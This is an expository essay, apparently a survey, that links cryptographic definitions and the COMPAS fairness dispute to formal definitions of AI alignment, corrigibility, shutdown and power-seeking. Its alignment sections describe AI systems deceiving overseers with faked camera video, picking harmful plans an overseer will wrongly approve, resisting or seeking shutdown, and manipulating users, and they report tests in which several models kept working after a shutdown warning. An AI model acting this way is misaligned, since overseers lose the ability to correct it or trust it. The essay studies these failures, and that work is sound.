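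Even the one-bit version is impossible. Pick two secret random strings, a and b, each 100 bits long, and write two programs:

- **C** outputs b if its input is a, and zeros otherwise.
- **D** takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

An adversary who has the code of both programs can feed C to D and get 1. Obfuscation doesn't prevent this, since the obfuscated programs must still do what the originals did. If the adversary has a program Z that always outputs zeros in place of C, it can feed Z to D and get 0 (unless b is all zeros), so it can tell C from Z.

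A simulator that can only query C and D as black boxes can't give C to D as input, because it doesn't have C's code. C's box returns zeros unless the simulator guesses a, and D's box returns 0 unless the simulator submits a program that turns a into b. Each guess succeeds with probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The random-oracle counterexample, in which a signer ran messages as programs, also relied on the difference between having a program's code and only being able to query it.

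Barak and colleagues merge C and D into one program with a switch, so the result applies to a single program. When programs accept only inputs of a fixed length, the scrambled C may be too long to feed to D, so they let the adversary run C on an encrypted copy of a, one logical step at a time. This needs secure encryption, but any efficient obfuscator could be used to build it, so efficient virtual black-box obfuscators can't exist whether or not secure encryption does.

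The researchers admitted that their counterexample was somewhat contrived. But they also built encryption and signature schemes that meet the standard security definitions, yet let anyone who holds a program that encrypts or signs with the secret key recover that key, however well the program is obfuscated. Diffie and Hellman's method therefore can't work for every cipher.

### A weaker definition with no obvious use

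Barak and colleagues proposed a substitute, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. It requires that, for any two programs C₁ and C₂ that have the same size and compute the same function, every efficient adversary A satisfies

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C₁|).

This definition applies the two-message test to programs. The impossibility proof doesn't affect it, because the definition covers only pairs of programs that compute the same function, and C and Z compute different ones.

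It's hard to see what the definition does promise. An obfuscator with unlimited time could meet it by listing all programs of the right size in alphabetical order and choosing the first that computes the same function. Goldwasser and Rothblum pointed out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) that the result could be a small program that reveals a great deal.

They also gave the best early argument for it, building on an observation in the 2001 work. Suppose another obfuscator R hides a secret in a program P. If we apply O to R(P), the secret stays hidden, because anyone holding R(P) could have applied O themselves. We can also pad P with useless instructions until it is as long as R(P), then apply O to the padded program. The two inputs to O have the same size and compute the same function, so nobody can tell the outputs apart, and the secret must be hidden in both. An efficient indistinguishability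 obfuscator therefore hides whatever any other obfuscator of similar output size could hide, though it can't hide a secret that no obfuscator can hide.

That was reassuring, but it didn't give anyone a use for the definition. In *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (2013), Garg, Gentry and colleagues reviewed the earlier work and knew of only one application, removing watermarks from software. They saw that they could make the definition useful by writing programs that have several equivalent forms.

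Their warm-up example encrypts a bit so that anyone who can solve a puzzle can read it. The puzzle could be the three-colouring problem from the zero-knowledge proofs. The sender writes a program that outputs the bit if its input is a valid colouring and outputs nothing otherwise, then publishes the obfuscated program. If no valid colouring exists, the program containing 0 and the program containing 1 both output nothing on every input. They compute the same function, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable and the bit is hidden.

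Garg and colleagues used the same idea to solve the main open problem in *functional encryption*, where a key lets its holder compute one particular function of the encrypted data and learn nothing else. The citation for the IEEE Computer Society's Test of Time 2013 Award credits them with showing that the definition might be achievable and that it was useful. By 2020, more than a hundred papers had used the definition.

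The paper's obfuscator relied on a new mathematical assumption, as did every later proposal until 2020, and attackers broke several of these assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then gave a construction that relies on four assumptions other researchers had introduced for other purposes. Two concern linear equations with random errors added, one concerns groups of a kind already common in cryptography, and one concerns pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. All four must hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time.

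Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026) report in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* that a quantum computer would break the construction's assumption about groups, and that nobody has a replacement built on well-founded assumptions. Lattice-based proposals use new assumptions, many of them already broken, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025). Practical use is also some way off. The roadmap for *Machina iO*, a project by the Ethereum research group PSE, has a 2026 goal of obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits, or eight characters of text.

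Even so, Barhoush and colleagues call indistinguishability obfuscation a "central hub of modern cryptography". Rogaway judges a definition by how much a community uses it. Indistinguishability obfuscation passes that test among theorists, although it never matched what people had meant by "unintelligible".

### Two kinds of fair prediction

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called it biased against Black defendants. Among people in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, analysed the same data in its *Response to ProPublica* and rejected this conclusion, arguing that a high-risk label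 was about equally reliable for both groups.

Both could be right, as Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short equation. It relates four numbers for each group:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of the group who reoffend.
- **Predictive value (PPV):** the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- **Miss rate (FNR):** the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
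- **False-positive rate (FPR):** the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

Northpointe wanted equal predictive value across groups. ProPublica's complaint was about unequal error rates, meaning the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

As a fraction of the whole group, p(1 − FNR) are correctly labelled high risk and (1 − p)FPR are wrongly labelled high risk. By the definition of predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each correct one. So (1 − p)FPR = p(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV, and dividing by 1 − p gives

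FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
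| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

If the false-positive rate were 0.20 in both groups and the miss rate stayed at 0.3, there would be 100 false positives in group A and 140 in group B, so the predictive value would be 78% in A and 60% in B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently depending on their group.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false-positive rates were 45% and 23%, respectively, and the miss rates were 28% and 48%. With these numbers, the equation gives predictive values of about 62% and 59%, which are close, as Northpointe claimed. The base rates are also disputable, because such data usually record new arrests rather than crimes, and the police may arrest one group more readily.

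COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10, but using scores instead of labels doesn't avoid the problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They treated a score as a probability and set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't.

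Let those two averages be x and y. In a group with base rate p, the average score is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires it to equal p. Rearranging gives

(1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

Since x and y are the same for both groups, this can hold for two different values of p only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means predicting everyone's behaviour perfectly. Otherwise the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem doesn't depend on the method used to calculate the scores, so it also applies to a human judge.

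### Fairness definitions ten years later

The argument about COMPAS continued after the theorem. An analysis by researchers in The Washington Post (2016) traced it to "a subtle ethical question", and noted that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had cited the controversy while upholding the use of COMPAS in sentencing. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe quoted the view that the tool might be unbiased for the sentencer and biased for the defendant. The company was still publishing defences of COMPAS in 2024, according to the reading list in CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case in which students choose between the definitions as a political and moral matter.

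Researchers have since added more definitions of fairness and more impossibility theorems. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts that designers of educational and employment tests had already proposed several incompatible definitions by the 1970s. Its main result is that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify that a system is fair.

In 2011, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another definition of fairness, which requires similar people to get similar treatment. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that the definition requires nothing in particular for people who are dissimilar, and that it doesn't compose, so a system built from fair parts may be unfair. Someone also has to decide which people count as similar, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that decision.

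Other researchers study how large the violations have to be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) derives an equation linking the sizes of different violations, which is more useful to a court than a proof that perfection is impossible. But the size of a violation can be measured as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can lead to different conclusions. If a better tool raises the predictive value in the example above to 0.95 and cuts the miss rate to 0.05, the false-positive rates fall to 5% and 2.1%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 3. Yet people in group A who don't reoffend are still 2.3 times as likely to get a high-risk label. Most researchers measure the difference, but *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio, as ProPublica did in its best-known finding.

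The base rates might change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people behave the same way whatever the classifier does. Changes in behavior could eventually reduce the conflict in some settings, but that doesn't help a court decide what to do about today's defendants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners have to choose which trade-off to make in each context.

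### Why only one field found a replacement

Everyone who worked on obfuscation wanted to hide as much as possible, and the only obstacle was mathematical. They also lost nothing by adopting the weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. Any virtual black-box obfuscator would have met it too, because a simulator that can only query programs can't distinguish two that behave identically. And since an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides whatever any other obfuscator could, researchers had no competing aim to defend.

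In algorithmic fairness, equal predictive value and equal error rates are each achievable alone. The theorems rule out only the combination, so supporters of either definition can keep it. Equal predictive value serves a judge, who needs the label to mean the same thing for everyone, while equal error rates serve a defendant who won't reoffend and cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled. A compromise that relaxes both conditions gives each of them less than their preferred definition would.

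A shared goal wasn't enough for obfuscation, however. The weaker definition attracted little interest for twelve years, until Garg and colleagues found a use for it. The conflict over fairness also need not be equally severe in every use. Chouldechova, who described fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", pointed out that some risk scores are used to decide who gets help rather than who gets punished. A high-risk label is then a benefit, and the people wrongly labeled low risk have the most reason to complain. People who agree about which mistakes do the most harm in one such use might agree on a definition for it without agreeing on a definition of fairness in general.

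## 2021–2026: The argument over whether alignment can follow cryptography

Most of what alignment researchers want from an AI system has no accepted definition. This is a more basic problem than the one in algorithmic fairness, where researchers had several exact definitions and couldn't agree on which to use. Alignment researchers also disagree about whether the history of cryptography is a reason to expect accepted definitions.

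### Stories about failure

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said he works by thinking of a way to train an AI system, then looking for a plausible story in which a system trained that way deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he looks for a better training method, even if the story is unlikely to come true.

One of Christiano's examples is a system that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, then chooses the plan whose predicted video human judges like best. The system has a better model of the world than the judges do, and it finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows the judges fake video that looks better than anything it could really achieve. Giving the judges AI assistants to point out what they have missed may not solve the problem. The system may have information that no camera shows, such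 as what code is running on some computer, and the assistants may have no way to get at it.

Christiano argued that modern cryptography began in much the same way. People told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into definitions such as semantic security. Mental poker fits his account well. Lipton showed how a player could learn something about the hidden cards, and Goldwasser and Micali wrote a definition that ruled it out.

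But anyone could check Lipton's story with a little arithmetic. Christiano admitted that nobody can specify a story about the whole world so precisely, so somebody has to judge whether it is plausible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he couldn't apply the method because he didn't know which stories Christiano would accept.

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than on a proof. Without formal definitions, this standard is close to the one cryptographers used to judge ciphers before 1982.

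### Definitions that hold up under pressure

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that alignment needs exact definitions because AI systems will optimise so hard for whatever target people give them. He starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure of what you want stops being a good measure once somebody tries to maximise it. In a well-known story, a Soviet factory with a target for the number of nails made tiny, useless ones. When the planners changed the target to total weight, it made nails that were just big lumps of steel.

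Wentworth calls a definition that survives this pressure a *true name*, and his main example comes from security. Suppose engineers worry that a device's radio emissions reveal its internal signals, so they design it to make the correlation between the two zero. That isn't enough. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero, because the positive and negative values of X cancel out, but anyone who receives Y = 0 knows X exactly. The engineers should instead require the *mutual information* to be zero:

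I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of values that can occur. Here it is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if P(x | y) = P(x) for all such pairs, and then nobody can learn anything about X from Y, however cleverly they analyse it. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy, with X as the message and Y as the ciphertext.

One critic objected that engineers can't confirm zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements. Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Let u(x) be the true value of an option x, and let v(x) be a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε. If a is the option that maximises the proxy and b is the best option, then

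u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

Maximising the proxy therefore gives a result at most 2ε worse than the true optimum. The factory's targets failed because, although reasonable for ordinary nails, they were badly wrong for strange ones.

A more serious objection is that two signals can each pass Wentworth's test but reveal the secret when combined. Suppose the secret is a random bit K, the radio signal is an independent random bit R, and the device's power use shows whether K and R are equal. Neither the radio signal nor the power use has any mutual information with K, but together they reveal it. The two hospitals' tables exposed Alice's illness in a similar way. Engineers have to apply the condition to everything an adversary can observe, taken together, so they need an attack model as well as a formula.

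Shannon's condition was also impractical for most purposes, so cryptographers had to relax it. Even if alignment researchers find a true name for something they want, they may have to build on a weaker substitute.

### Discovered or constructed

Wentworth treats robust definitions as things to be found, as physicists found the right concepts of force and mass. Rogaway, a cryptographer, argues instead that his field invented its definitions and could have chosen others, and that these choices shaped which questions it asked. For example, the early definitions described what happens as keys grow without limit, partly because the people who wrote them came from a branch of computer science that already worked that way. He thinks this led theorists to neglect efficiency and look down on ciphers that use a shared key.

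His most telling example concerns hash functions. These compress inputs of any length to, say, 160 bits, so some pairs of inputs must produce the same output. Designers want such collisions to be hard to find. But for any particular hash function, there is a very short program that simply prints a collision already written into it. Even if nobody knows how to write that program, it exists, so no hash function can meet the definition "no efficient algorithm outputs a collision".

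In 1987 Ivan Damgård concluded that theorists had to study families of hash functions, with a key to pick one out. Rogaway believed this as a graduate student, although real hash functions such as SHA-1 have no key. In 2006 he pointed out that theorists could keep unkeyed functions if they reworded their theorems, so that each proof gave an explicit recipe for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. Keys had seemed mathematically necessary because of how people usually stated theorems.

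These views suggest different ways to look for definitions. Wentworth would compare many examples of a concept, define the concept by the mathematical structure they share, and then prove that anything fitting the definition has the other properties people expect. This soon leads away from ethics, because to say exactly what it means for an AI system to "want" an apple, researchers must first say how the system represents the world and what makes something in that representation correspond to a real apple.

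Rogaway's experience supports starting with what practitioners are already trying to do. Researchers would write a simple definition that gives the adversary generous powers, see whether others can build on it, and expect to revise it. He thinks theorists could have defined authenticated encryption ten or twenty years earlier if they had looked at what engineers wanted.

The history partly supports each of them. Three definitions of secure encryption turned out to be equivalent, as Wentworth might hope, though only after Sloan adjusted them. Indistinguishability obfuscation never matched anyone's intuitions and succeeded because people found uses for it.

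Judging a definition by later use takes time and requires some failures. Cryptographers can publish a scheme and let strangers attack it before anyone relies on it. Wentworth worries that a misaligned system will look fine at first glance, and that people may learn of their mistake too late to correct it. Rogaway's test therefore seems reasonable for properties that researchers can check on today's systems, but risky for those that matter only once a system is far more capable.

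### Reasons for pessimism

A reader, apparently Wei Dai, asked Christiano why the analogy with cryptography didn't make him much more pessimistic. Dai has designed protocols for anonymous communication and digital money, and is involved with a company that makes software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers.

Dai also appears to have written another comment, arguing that cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack and then find schemes that achieve it. Attackers broke the earliest deployed public-key schemes. Alignment concepts are harder to define and experiment on than cryptographic ones. An idea that is only close to right could even make things worse, because people might feel safe enough to build more powerful systems.

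TLS 1.3, the version of web encryption that finally dropped the feature Bleichenbacher had attacked, came thirty-six years after Goldwasser and Micali's first definition.

Christiano wasn't sure how to answer. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a practical system's security proof doesn't cover, and such systems fail mostly because nobody makes security a priority. He guessed that SSH had weaknesses of this kind that experts already knew about. He said he might become more pessimistic if someone showed him cases where the analysis had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

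Chosen-ciphertext attacks fit Christiano's account, since theorists had defined them years before Bleichenbacher used one against web servers. But cryptography also has the subtle cases he asked for. Nobody noticed the gap in OAEP's proof for seven years, or the flaw in OCB2's proof for fourteen. Leading experts who cared a great deal about security made both mistakes.

Christiano also replied that the two fields may be fundamentally different, because cryptographers can't get rid of their adversaries, while alignment researchers are mainly trying to avoid creating one.

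### What would the definition say?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2022. The team hoped that theorems about interactive proofs could show how a weak but honest judge might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI system to tell the truth, an idea behind proposals for debate between AI systems. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), Aaronson objects that those theorems apply only to statements already written in mathematics. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" that way, and more time might not change that. Aaronson suggests that writing it mathematically may be 90% of the problem, but he still hopes the approach will lead somewhere.

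Goldwasser makes a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). When she became interested in using cryptography for alignment, she looked up the term and found that it meant aligning AI with human values. She says she has no idea what that means, because human values look like "a moving target".

Her own early work seems to offer a reply. "No meaningful information" was also vague, but she and Micali never had to define "meaningful", because they required the ciphertext to hide everything about the message. Alignment researchers can't copy this directly, because any useful AI system has to favour some outcomes over others and so can't serve all possible values equally.

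Secure computation is a more promising model, because its definition takes the task as given and leaves people to decide whether the task is worth doing. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, made a related point in an October 2025 talk. He accepted that "what humans want" leaves open which humans, on which subjects and in what sense of "want", but argued that many research tools work whichever answers people choose. This helps only if somebody can eventually state the task. Cryptographers can do that for comparing two numbers, but nobody can yet do it for running a company well.

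Researchers can also ask exact questions that don't mention values. Aaronson describes one from Christiano, the *no-coincidence conjecture*. It concerns neural networks with 2n input bits and n output numbers, where an output with no positive numbers counts as a catastrophe. If n is 10, there are about a million possible inputs. If the network behaves randomly, each input has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so about 1,000 inputs should cause one. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a network with random weights had no such inputs. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network avoids catastrophe on every input, there is short, easily checked evidence that distinguishes it from a random network with at least 99% confidence.

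Aaronson doubts this, because a network might be safe for some inscrutable reason. But the question has an answer, which would tell researchers something about how much they can learn by examining a network's weights. Even this question had to be revised, because for some choices of the function each neuron computes, a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input, which usually makes the two cases impossible to tell apart. Aaronson and John Dunbar worked out which choices avoid the problem, at least for networks far wider than they are deep.

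### Adversaria and Basinland

A definition has to be more exact if something will search for its gaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset* (2017), argued that AI safety resembles computer security because a system smarter than its designers may find ways to pursue its objective that they never foresaw. Quintin Pope disagreed in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), arguing that when researchers train an AI system to have good values, there is usually no clever adversary looking for flaws in their method. Critics replied that the intelligence to worry about is the system's own. If training goes badly, Pope's argument may hold at the start but no longer hold by the end.

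In his talk, Irving treated this as an open question and described two extreme possibilities. He borrowed the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that cryptographers might be living in, depending on which mathematical problems are hard.

In *Adversaria*, training and use produce capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Suppose an overseer mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A system that proposes a harmful plan by accident will almost certainly be caught. But a system that can think of a million harmful plans and predict the overseer's mistakes can choose from about 100 that the overseer would approve. Researchers here need worst-case definitions like those in cryptography, because a definition that covers only typical behaviour is useless against such a system. Irving warned that partial solutions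 can create a false sense of security.

In *Basinland*, alignment is still hard, but training tolerates some error. If a system starts within a certain distance of the intended behaviour, training pulls it the rest of the way, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin. For example, if each round halves the remaining error, less than a thousandth of the original error is left after ten rounds. Researchers then only need a definition good enough to tell whether a system is within that distance, and they can combine several imperfect methods to get it there.

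Irving doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, and points out that we could be in Basinland without knowing it. Researchers who insist on worst-case definitions in Basinland waste effort and may delay useful systems. Settling for rough definitions in Adversaria would be a worse mistake, because researchers may lose control of a system they believed was safe. Irving favours work that would help in either case, such as methods for examining a model's internal workings.

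He also thinks it would be valuable to learn that alignment is fundamentally hard, because governments and companies could then plan around that. Impossibility proofs were useful in privacy and obfuscation because they led researchers to look for definitions they could meet. But Dwork and Naor had to state Dalenius's goal exactly before they could prove that it was impossible to achieve.

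## 2015–2026: Direct definitions of corrigibility, power-seeking, deception and goals

Some alignment researchers have written exact definitions anyway, one property at a time. In cryptography and privacy, people came to trust a definition when separately written versions agreed, its guarantee held under composition, someone built a system that met it, and people outside the field used it. Among alignment properties, corrigibility has the longest record on these four criteria.

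### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a miniature version in which the only correction is a shutdown button. They wanted a system that

1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it,
3. has no incentive to press it or get it pressed,
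4. builds other systems only if those obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Suppose a system picks whichever action has the highest expected score. It scores outcomes with a function U_N until someone presses a shutdown button, and then with U_S, which rewards shutting down. If shutting down scores less than working, the system has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it scores more, the system has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

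*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed for an AI with explosives attached, balances the two. After the system takes an action a, it scores U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

Both cases now have the same expected score, so the system gains nothing by using resources to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down when told to, but it chooses its actions exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes new failures.

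Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the system just watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] would be 10, and the correction term would give the system 10 on tails as well. The system therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition. If an arm already existed that pressed the button on heads, the system would remove it, which violates the second condition. The system also violates the fourth condition, because if it writes software for construction machinery, it won't spend even a second making the machinery respond to a button it treats as irrelevant.

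Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, later proved that a safety layer can add corrigibility to very capable agents in "non-hostile universes". This condition is a weak attack model, because it assumes that the universe contains no forces strong enough to break the layer.

Not all researchers accept the five conditions. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes deliberately violating the third by giving a system the goal of being shut down. If the system escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might threaten people to make them press the button, but the later paper presents this problem as less serious.

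### Deference from uncertainty

In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the system is uncertain about what its user wants and treats the user's decision as evidence. Suppose a plan has, by the system's estimate, a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, going ahead is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting for a user who always allows good plans and stops bad ones is worth 6, so the system waits.

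If the user makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 3. Above 40%, the system does better by ignoring the user. A system that is 95% sure of its plan ignores anyone who errs more than 5% of the time, even when its confidence is mistaken, which is one of the cases where people most need to correct it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if the system can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work showing that even an aligned system may resist shutdown when it knows things its user doesn't.

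### A definition that includes the human

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, defined *shutdown instructability*, which covers both the system and its overseer. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system and everything it has built shut down, and U the human's utility. The definition has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we imagine setting the request by hand, so the system must obey even requests that it would normally have prevented.
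- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can see, shutting down has higher expected utility than continuing.
- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0, so the system can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Suppose a chatbot is worth 1 to the half of users who enjoy it, −1 to the rest, and 0 once it shuts down. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate people and stops when asked is worth ½ on average. Now suppose another chatbot tricks users into giving the wrong instruction, works out what they want, and does the opposite of what they said. It is also worth ½, but it fails because it isn't obedient.

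Any system that meets the definition has non-negative expected utility. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has non-negative expected utility under the caution condition.

Cryptographers had been encouraged when different definitions agreed, and Carey and Everitt found some agreement of this kind too. In 2020 Alexander Turner had proposed *non-obstruction*, which requires that people would do at least as well with the system on as with it off, even if their values changed. Carey and Everitt proved that this is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, with no requirement of caution, as long as the change in values doesn't make people less vigilant.

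The main weakness is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt's algorithm is correct by construction because it maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, but it needs to know that utility. They concede that anyone who could specify the utility could simply tell the system to maximise it. Their definition also permits some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still let it continue.

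A stricter definition would have to separate manipulation from advice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews many attempts to do this and expresses doubt that manipulation has a useful "true name". As a stopgap, Max Harms proposed comparing people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising any difference. But telling someone a true fact can change what they want, so this also penalises good advice.

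### Indifference to how long it runs

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on to the outcome of being shut down will reliably act to prevent shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference will act to cause it. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it tampers with the shutdown button, apart from the effects of doing so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this condition is implausible once a person has asked the agent to stop, since an agent that cares at all about people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying them.

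Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing an agent's preferences about how long it runs before shutdown. The agent may prefer one *trajectory* (a complete record of what it does and what happens) to another only if both have the same length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything it values to make its life longer or shorter.

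Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents towards this, with Thornley among the authors. They use two scores. If Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l,

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l),

which is highest when all lengths are equally likely. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, averaged over lengths.

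Suppose an agent can collect one coin before it shuts down after two steps. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown by three steps, it can collect two coins. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while the new kind presses it half the time. The new agent has a Neutrality of 1 bit, the maximum when there are two possible episode lengths, and full Usefulness.

Thorstad calls the lost coins a "safety tax" that can grow without limit. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the agent would still take it only half the time and collect 50.5 on average. This is a drawback for any task that requires a system to keep itself running, but Thornley set out to build an agent that ignores what it could gain by delaying shutdown. Another limitation is that the agent still tampers with the button half the time, because it loses nothing by doing so.

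When tampering did have a downside, Cullen and colleagues found that training cut the average probability that a language model would influence its own shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Researchers have therefore built systems that meet the definition in small tests, though only approximately.

### Five goals in order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain type. It then replaces the single function with five separate scores for deference, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task, in descending order of weight. The weights fall so steeply that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one.

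Suppose deference has a weight of 100, the task has a weight of 1, and task outcomes are worth between −10 and 10. An assistant that waits for approval scores 1 for deference, and one that acts without it scores −1. Acting without approval therefore loses 200 points for deference and gains at most 20 from the task. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round always waits, never lies and leaves the switch alone.

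It waits before every action, however harmless. A system that writes software might take thousands of steps, and someone would have to approve each one.

Nayebi's extension to many rounds excludes any system that plans far ahead. The system values each round at γ times the one before, and the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights. One of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and the combined weights are more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9.

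Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. We could build an agent that misbehaves only if a given program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. He argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but this seems too strong as stated. An agent could pick a random three-colouring of a graph and misbehave only if the colouring is valid. Sampling could show that misbehaviour is rare, but proving that its probability is exactly zero would require proving that the graph has no valid three-colouring, and no one knows how to do that quickly for graphs in general.

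Still, Nayebi, who belongs to neither of the earlier groups, uses Carey and Everitt's definition to prove that his system benefits people, which is one clear case of use by an outsider. His definition also requires every sub-agent to be corrigible, a limited form of composition that doesn't cover systems other people build. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not compose in general, because systems that each behave as intended can still do harm through their interactions.

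Researchers have tested AI models for shutdown resistance without waiting for a definition. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, managed to keep working between 88% and 95% of the time. But the models had also been told to finish the problems. Thorstad reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Whether the first result counts as disobedience depends on what counts as a clear request, and the formal definitions assume that this is already settled.

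### Power-seeking

Many goals are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off. In 2021 Turner and colleagues made this worry exact by measuring how useful a situation is to an agent whose goal we don't know. They draw a reward function R at random, which assigns a reward to every state of the environment, and define

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V_R(s) − R(s)].

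Here V_R(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next.

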